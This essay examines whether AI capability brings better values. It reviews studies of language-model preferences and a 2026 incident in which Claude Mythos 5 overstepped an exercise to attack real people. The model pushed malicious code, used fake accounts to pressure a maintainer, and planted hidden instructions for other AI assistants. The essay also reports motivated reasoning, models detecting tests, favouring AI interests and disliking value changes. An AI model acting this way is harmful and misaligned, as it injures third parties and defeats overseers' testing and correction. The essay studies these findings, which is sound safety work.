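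In *Machines learning values* (Petersen, 2020), Petersen argues that people can learn a final goal by making a vague one more specific. His example is Howard Raiffa, an expert on decision theory who was trying to choose between his post at Columbia University and an offer from Harvard. A colleague told him to apply his own theories, and Raiffa is supposed to have replied, "Come on, Ernest. This is serious." In fact he and his wife did score the options on ten objectives. Petersen illustrates the problem with three objectives and invented scores:

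| | Research | Comfort | Culture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harvard | 7 | 8 | 4 |
| Columbia | 5 | 6 | 9 |

If the weights of the three objectives are 5, 3 and 2, Harvard has the higher average, 6.7 to 6.1, but if they are 3, 3 and 4, Columbia does, 6.9 to 6.1. The scores don't determine which weights the Raiffas should use. Petersen thinks some choices are still better than others, because the Raiffas also have a vaguer goal, something like happiness, and are trying to work out what it requires.

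This kind of reflection can change what someone pursues without any appeal to moral truths. It requires several goals and some uncertainty about how they fit together, so a machine whose only goal was to make paperclips would have much less to work out. If Heylighen is right that language models learn many partly conflicting values from human writing, they may be more like Raiffa than like the paperclip machine. Müller and Cannon's expectation that a capable machine would revise its goals is more plausible for a machine with such conflicting values. But the revised goals might be worse, just as a man who values both kindness and success may think hard about his life and decide he has been too kind.

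Petersen also sees a danger in letting a machine adjust its own final goals. The machine might change what it wants to match the way the world already is, which he calls "thinkful wishing", the opposite of wishful thinking. For example, a machine that was supposed to cure a disease might find the work difficult and decide that the disease wasn't so bad.

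## What existing AI systems show about capability and values

Several arguments about superintelligence depend on general claims about how ability and values are connected. Researchers can't experiment on a superintelligence, but they can test some of these claims on language models, which vary greatly in ability and will answer the same question thousands of times. Most of these tests measure a model's choices or statements. Only some address the harder question of whether a model with consistent answers also wants anything.

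### Preferences become more consistent with ability

If you prefer tea to coffee, coffee to water and water to tea, no set of utilities can describe your preferences, because tea would need a higher number than itself. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) looked for contradictions like this in 23 language models. They drew pairs from 500 possible outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property", and made each model choose one outcome from each pair. They asked about each pair repeatedly and in both orders, because the wording and order of a question can affect the answer.

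They then looked for a set of utilities that would explain each model's choices. Each outcome *x* gets an average utility μ(*x*) and a variance σ²(*x*), which allows for some inconsistency. The probability that the model chooses *x* over *y* is

P(*x* over *y*) = Φ((μ(*x*) − μ(*y*)) / √(σ²(*x*) + σ²(*y*)))

Φ is the standard bell-curve function, which turns 0 into a probability of 50% and large positive numbers into probabilities near 100%. If the average utility is 2 for the parrot and 1 for the property right, and both variances are 1, the number in brackets is 1/√2 ≈ 0.71, so the model should choose the parrot about 76% of the time.

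The utilities predicted choices better in more capable models, with capability measured by a broad multiple-choice exam called MMLU. More capable models also had circular preferences less often. Random answers would produce circular preferences in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes, since two of the eight possible answer patterns are circular. The largest models had them in less than 1% of sets.

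Larger models also came closer to the standard account of a rational agent in other ways. The value they put on a gamble was closer to its expected utility. When given open-ended questions, such as which one painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues could also estimate an outcome's utility from a model's internal activity, and their estimates were more accurate for larger models.

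These results make it somewhat easier to describe a neural network as having a utility function, but they don't show that the network has a separate part that engineers could replace. A model might be consistent simply because it has learned which outcomes people usually prefer and reports them reliably.

The utilities of different models also became more alike as the models became more capable. Mazeika and colleagues suspect that the main cause is overlapping training data. If they are right, this convergence gives little support to the view that intelligence leads every mind to the same moral truths.

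### Whether these preferences motivate anything

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether language models work harder for outcomes they strongly prefer, as people usually do. They first repeated the earlier procedure on seven newer models, including DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4 mini. The outcomes concerned political policies and lives saved across different countries, religions and animal species. The fitted utilities correctly predicted 94% of the choices not used to fit them, so these models had consistent preferences too.

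The models then competed at writing essays, summaries of grant proposals, reports on technical failures and translations from Chinese. Each model was told that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if its work was the best. It did each task once for an outcome it ranked high and once for one it ranked low. Three other language models judged which piece was better without knowing what the prize was.

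Over 8,400 comparisons, the judges preferred the work done for the favoured outcome 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a clear effect. Even the prospect of saving 1,000 human lives didn't produce better work than no prize at all. Zhou and Ackerman also changed the prompt in other ways, to check that the models could do better or worse and that the judges would notice:

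| Comparison | How often the judges preferred the first version |
|---|---|
| Prize the model ranks highly, against one it ranks low | 51.2% |
| Prompt that urges the model to do its best, against one that doesn't | 76.8% |
| Model told it is "world-class", against "skilled" | 61.2% |
| Prize that would fund something harmful, against no prize | 40.5% |

The second row rules out the explanation that the models were already doing their best. Zhou and Ackerman conclude that the standard method doesn't find the kind of desires that motivate animals and people, so an alarming preference is not necessarily a danger.

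The last row complicates this conclusion. The models did worse work when success would have paid for something harmful, even after Zhou and Ackerman removed outright refusals. So what a prize would pay for can affect a model's behaviour, at least when developers have probably trained the model to avoid it. The experiment also tested effort, but many jobs consist of making choices. If a hospital used a model to decide which patients to treat first, the model's choices would affect patients whether or not it also worked harder for the ones it favoured.

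Other researchers have found gaps between what models say and what they do. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) estimated models' preferences from direct questions, then used them to predict how the models would act in the last round of a game, when they had no later moves to plan for. Predictions and results differed most consistently over how much money the model won for itself. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) cites a study in which the apparent consistency of a model's values depended strongly on how the researchers asked about them. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, warn that people who give models questionnaires about cultural values often don't check whether the results come from the model or from the test's design.

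### Whether more capable models are more humane

Preferences can be consistent and still terrible, as Petersen's example of a consistent Caligula shows. Mazeika and colleagues found that more capable models were more strongly opposed to outcomes that would give an AI power through force, though some capable models were exceptions. But models in general moderately favoured outcomes that would give an AI power without coercion, and this tendency did not change with capability.

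More capable models were also more opposed to having their values changed. Mazeika and colleagues described futures in which a model's preference between two outcomes would reverse. Larger models disliked these futures more when the reversal was bigger. Bostrom would expect this from an agent protecting its goals, but the models only rated descriptions. The researchers note that the result doesn't show current models actively resisting such changes.

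*Do LLMs Have Values?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared 106 models with about 95,000 respondents to the World Values Survey, which asks people in many countries what matters to them. The researchers asked each model 150,000 questions, then placed people and models on ten scales, including power, tradition, benevolence and hedonism, from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of values.

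The models did not resemble the population of any country. Leading closed models, which companies offer without publishing their weights, were at an average distance of 0.984 from the human average, compared with a baseline of 0.527 for people. Smaller open models were closer, at 0.752. Of 21 representative models, 11 varied less in their answers than the people of any one country did. Most leading models were closest to a type of person that makes up about a tenth of the survey's respondents and puts a high value on excitement, power and independence.

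More capable models were not reliably closer to people. GPT-3.5 Turbo was at a distance of 1.079, the much more capable GPT-5 was at 0.974, and Gemini 2.5 Pro was further away than either, at 1.505. Claude Opus 4.6 was much closer, at 0.608, but Hunyuan 7B, a small open model, was closer still, at 0.410. Which company trained a model, and how, seems to matter at least as much as the model's capability.

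A model's distance from the average person doesn't measure how humane it is, because the model could be giving either more or less weight to strangers' welfare than most people do. Many of the leading models' differences from people had nothing to do with concern for strangers. Their highest scores were often for excitement, independence and pleasure, and it is unclear what it means for a chatbot to value an exciting life.

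Zhang and colleagues also compared models' answers with and without written reasoning beforehand. This is a very small test of the idea that reflection improves values. Reasoning raised scores for hedonism and achievement most, by about 0.05 each, and hardly changed scores for concern for others. Overall, scores shifted towards the human average in models trained to follow instructions, but the direction was much less consistent in models without that training. Thinking about a survey question is very different from examining one's own final goals, so these results are weak evidence about what a superintelligence would conclude.

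Judging simple moral cases, by contrast, doesn't seem to require much ability. Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026), in *Value Entanglement*, asked people and models to rate sentences describing good and bad acts, such as donating a kidney and selling fake cancer medicine. Even the moral ratings of a small model, Qwen2.5 7B, correlated with people's at 0.97. A test on which small models do this well can't show whether larger ones understand morality better, but harder dilemmas might.

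In the same experiment, Cho and colleagues wrote each sentence in several versions with different numbers of grammatical errors, and also asked for ratings of the grammar alone. People judged grammar separately from morality, but many of the open models did not. Qwen2.5 7B gave 9.29 out of 10 for grammar to a sentence about spending retirement savings on clean water for villages. It gave −3.77 to "I abandoned my children at a rest stop because they were being difficult", which contains no grammatical errors.

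A similar confusion affected price estimates. When a sentence mentioned an object such as a wristwatch in passing, Qwen2.5 7B's estimate of its price depended more on whether the act in the sentence was good than on what the object cost. Cho and colleagues call this "value entanglement" and think it may arise because people use the word "good" for deeds, meals and sentences alike. Larger open models were no less prone to it than smaller ones. The large closed models kept these kinds of value separate in their answers, but some smaller closed models did not.

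### Changing a model's values without reducing its ability

Bostrom's thesis implies that a designer could in principle change a mind's goals without changing its intelligence. But Railton's account of moral learning suggests that removing a mind's moral sensitivity might damage its other abilities.

Cho and colleagues tried something similar on a small scale. They compared a model's internal activity when it read about very good acts and very bad ones, and treated the difference as a direction that represents moral value. They then reversed the model's activity along that direction while it worked. The correlation between Qwen2.5 7B's moral ratings and people's fell from 0.92 to 0.68. But its judgements of grammar improved, and the correlation between its price estimates and real prices rose from 0.20 to as much as 0.55. Its ratings of unrelated things, such as the sizes of animals, did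 not change.

This is some evidence against Railton's suggestion, because the damage to the model's moral judgement did not spread to its other abilities. But rating sentences takes far less ability than running a laboratory, and the experiment interfered with the model's moral judgement rather than its goals.

Developers can also change values by more ordinary means. Mazeika and colleagues retrained a model to match the preferences of a simulated citizens' assembly, whose members they based on American census data. This reduced the model's political bias, including on questions not covered in training. Zhang and colleagues studied two small models and found that changing the prompt was enough to shift values in 13 of the 20 combinations of model and value they examined. Shifting either model's attitude to power took further training. They report that their methods did not reduce the models'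 general abilities.

In 2025, Betley and colleagues described a more worrying example, called emergent misalignment. They trained a model on the narrow task of writing code with security flaws that the user hadn't asked for. The model then behaved badly in conversations unrelated to code, for example by giving malicious advice. It could still write fluently and answer questions, so the training had not simply broken it.

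Cho and colleagues suggest that this happens because different kinds of good and bad are already close together inside a model, so training that shifts one shifts the others. They have not yet tested this explanation. If it is right, it gives some support to both optimists and pessimists. Teaching a model one good habit might improve it more widely, which would make Yudkowsky's near misses, minds with every human value except one, less likely. But teaching it one bad habit could make it worse in many more ways than its trainers intended.

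Developers can't rely on inspecting training data either, because a model's values can get worse without any obviously bad material in it. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues had a misaligned model write sequences of numbers, and removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. When they trained a second model on the remaining sequences, it became misaligned too. The effect appeared only when both models had started from the same base model or a very similar one.

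All these experiments support a practical version of the orthogonality thesis for existing models, because they show that changing a model's values can take fairly few resources and leave it about as capable as before. They don't show that this holds for every goal, since none of them involved trying to produce a highly capable model whose only goal was to make paperclips.

### When a model knows that an attack would do harm

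In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave several models a cybersecurity exercise. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes the task as retrieving a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left internet access on and switched off some safety filters. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, an AI agent went beyond the exercise and targeted real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. Nine of those 10 were among the 43 runs by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.

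In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real software project. It submitted the code, created several fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept it, and tried to trick other AI coding assistants with hidden instructions. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) states that no real-world harm resulted, but Anthropic still described the behaviour as concerning.

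Mythos 5 had described the maintainer as a "persona", meaning a made-up character in the exercise. It might therefore have attacked because it sincerely believed that nobody could get hurt. To find out, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the incident in a simulation:

1. On long tasks, software regularly replaces a model's record of its work with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code.
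2. They added up to 16 pieces of information which indicated or stated that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise, and that the model was on the real internet.
3. They let Mythos 5 carry on from the edited summary, with another program inventing the results of its actions.
4. Separately, they gave it the same summary and asked whether an attack would harm a real person and whether the exercise allowed it.

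After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would do harm and was not allowed. But the additions did not make it attack less, and even with all 16, it attacked in every run the researchers observed. When the summary also included a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

Mythos 5 was not the only model to do this. Six of the seven models in this comparison, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that an attack would harm real people. The size of this gap between what the models said and what they did depended partly on the question they were asked. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found clear evidence of a gap in just three models, all made by Anthropic.

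These results are direct evidence against the idea that a model able to recognise harm will avoid causing it. They are weaker evidence that a mind can fully appreciate that an act is wrong and do it anyway, as the amoralists in the debate over internalism do. The models answered the questions about harm in a separate conversation, so they had not given the right answers immediately before attacking. Only 11% to 57% of the attacks, depending on the model, included any explicit reasoning about harm.

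When Mythos 5 did think about the maintainer, it often reasoned badly. For example, it noticed that the project contained a file of instructions for an AI assistant, and concluded that the maintainer was an AI. Many human programmers use AI assistants, so the file was no evidence either way. The researchers listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument, all of which favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Careless reasoning would presumably have produced some mistakes in the other direction. Järviniemi and colleagues think this supports the hypothesis of "motivated reasoning", in which a model reaches whatever conclusion lets it continue with its task.

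A model that is tested often has some reason to expect another test, which may explain the original mistake. But it is a poor excuse for attacking after so many statements that the maintainer was real. The behaviour resembles the self-deception that Yudkowsky traced to tribal politics, although Mythos 5 did not evolve in a tribe. The model may have learned such excuses from human writing, or training for results may have rewarded whatever kept it working. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that the training meant to make Mythos 5 behave well may have influenced its answers to direct questions more than its conduct on long, difficult tasks. They say that finding out would require details of how Anthropic trained it.

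Claude Opus 5.5, a newer model, produced no attacks for the researchers to analyse in this part of the study. But its reasoning also showed more awareness that someone might be testing its alignment, and models with this awareness generally did not attack. Järviniemi and colleagues think this awareness may partly explain the improvement. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they realised they were being tested. Only improved training would make a model safer when nobody is testing it. Mythos 5.1, the successor to Mythos 5, was among the six models that still attacked.

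### Favouritism towards nations and towards AI

Pinker, Zador and LeCun expect machines to lack tribal goals, while people who think models absorb human values have reason to expect some. Mazeika and colleagues looked for favouritism by asking models to choose between outcomes such as saving different numbers of people from different countries. They fitted a curve to the answers for each country:

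U(*N*) = *a* × ln *N* + *b*

*N* is the number of lives, and *a* and *b* are numbers that the researchers estimated from the model's choices. They compared two countries' curves to find how many lives in one had the same utility for the model as one life in the other. For GPT-4o, about ten American lives were worth one Japanese life. The model also valued lives in Pakistan above lives in China, and both well above lives in the United States. If someone asks it directly, it may deny preferring any country's people.

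The ten-to-one figure exaggerates how strong the preference is. If *a* is 1 for both countries, a difference of only 2.3 in *b* produces that ratio, because ln 10 ≈ 2.3. On this curve, going from one life saved to ten adds as much utility as going from 100 to 1,000. Utility rises so slowly with the number of lives saved that a modest preference for one country produces a large exchange rate. The ranking is still indefensible, but it doesn't follow that GPT-4o would let ten Americans die to save one person in Japan.

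This doesn't look like ordinary loyalty either. Americans wrote a large share of the English text on the internet, so a model that had simply absorbed the writers' loyalties would probably favour Americans. The preference may instead come from what people write about different countries, or from later training, but we can't tell which from the experiment.

GPT-4o also valued its own well-being above that of a middle-class American, and the well-being of other AI systems above that of some people. Many models moderately favoured outcomes in which AIs similar to themselves would spread. These preferences look more like a tribal goal, with AIs as the tribe, but the researchers measured well-being in years of healthy life, which is hard to define for a chatbot. In Zhou and Ackerman's experiment, models didn't work harder to save lives in the countries or religions they ranked highly, so such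 a preference may affect a model's choices without motivating its behaviour more widely.

In 2025, Laurito and colleagues tested a more practical kind of favouritism by asking models to choose between items such as consumer products or scientific papers, one described by a person and the other by a language model. The models tended to choose the item described by a language model, and did so more often than human judges. This may only reflect a preference for the style the models had learned to write in. Whatever the cause, a job applicant who wrote without AI could lose out if a model chose whom to interview.

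There is less sign of a desire for status or dominance. In Zhang and colleagues' study, the human type closest to most leading models puts a high value on power, but none of the 12 closed models with listed profiles has power among its three strongest values. Together with more capable models' opposition to coercive power, this gives Pinker some support. But this evidence comes from questionnaires and hypothetical choices, and Mythos 5 manipulated a stranger in pursuit of a task without any apparent wish to dominate them. The instrumental convergence thesis predicts that kind of danger, and a survey of a model's final values could easily miss it.

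### Why a superintelligence might be different

The models in these experiments cover only a small part of the range of possible intelligence. Mazeika and colleagues compared models up to about the level of GPT-4o, which newer systems have far surpassed. Zhou and Ackerman left out the most advanced models because testing them cost too much, and they warn that the kind of motives they failed to find could still appear in future models. A trend that holds between a weak chatbot and a good one might level off or reverse long before superintelligence. If models became more opposed to coercive power because they learned which answers people approve of, the trend might also be weak evidence of what they would do with real power.

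Better models may also be harder to test. Järviniemi and colleagues left OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra out of their replay of the incident because it recognised the simulation too often for them to trust the results. Suppose an unsafe model attacks in 40% of situations it believes are real. If it believes ten tests in a row are real, it has a 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%, chance of passing them all, so ten passes would be strong evidence that a model was safe. If it recognises 95% of tests and behaves well in those, it attacks in only 0.05 × 0.4 = 2% of tests and has about an 82% chance of passing ten in a row, so ten passes would be almost no evidence of safety.

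Even bad behaviour is harder to interpret when a model has correctly described its surroundings as simulated, because it might act differently in the real world. Järviniemi and colleagues still recommend counting such behaviour as important evidence. In the original incident, Mythos 5 described real people as simulated, and some models have described their surroundings as a simulation while doing ordinary work.

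Present models also have few of the options a superintelligence would have. A model that fails to get its code accepted by a software project has little chance of escaping the consequences or taking over anything larger. Its restraint may depend on those poor odds, since an AI that mildly dislikes harming people might hold back only because it would probably fail. No current experiment can give a model a 95% chance of taking over the world to see what it does.

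Results from one model may not apply to the next. Zhang and colleagues found that values shifted between successive versions from the same company, and that the direction of the shift depended on how developers had trained them. A superintelligence might come after many more such changes, some designed by other AI systems.
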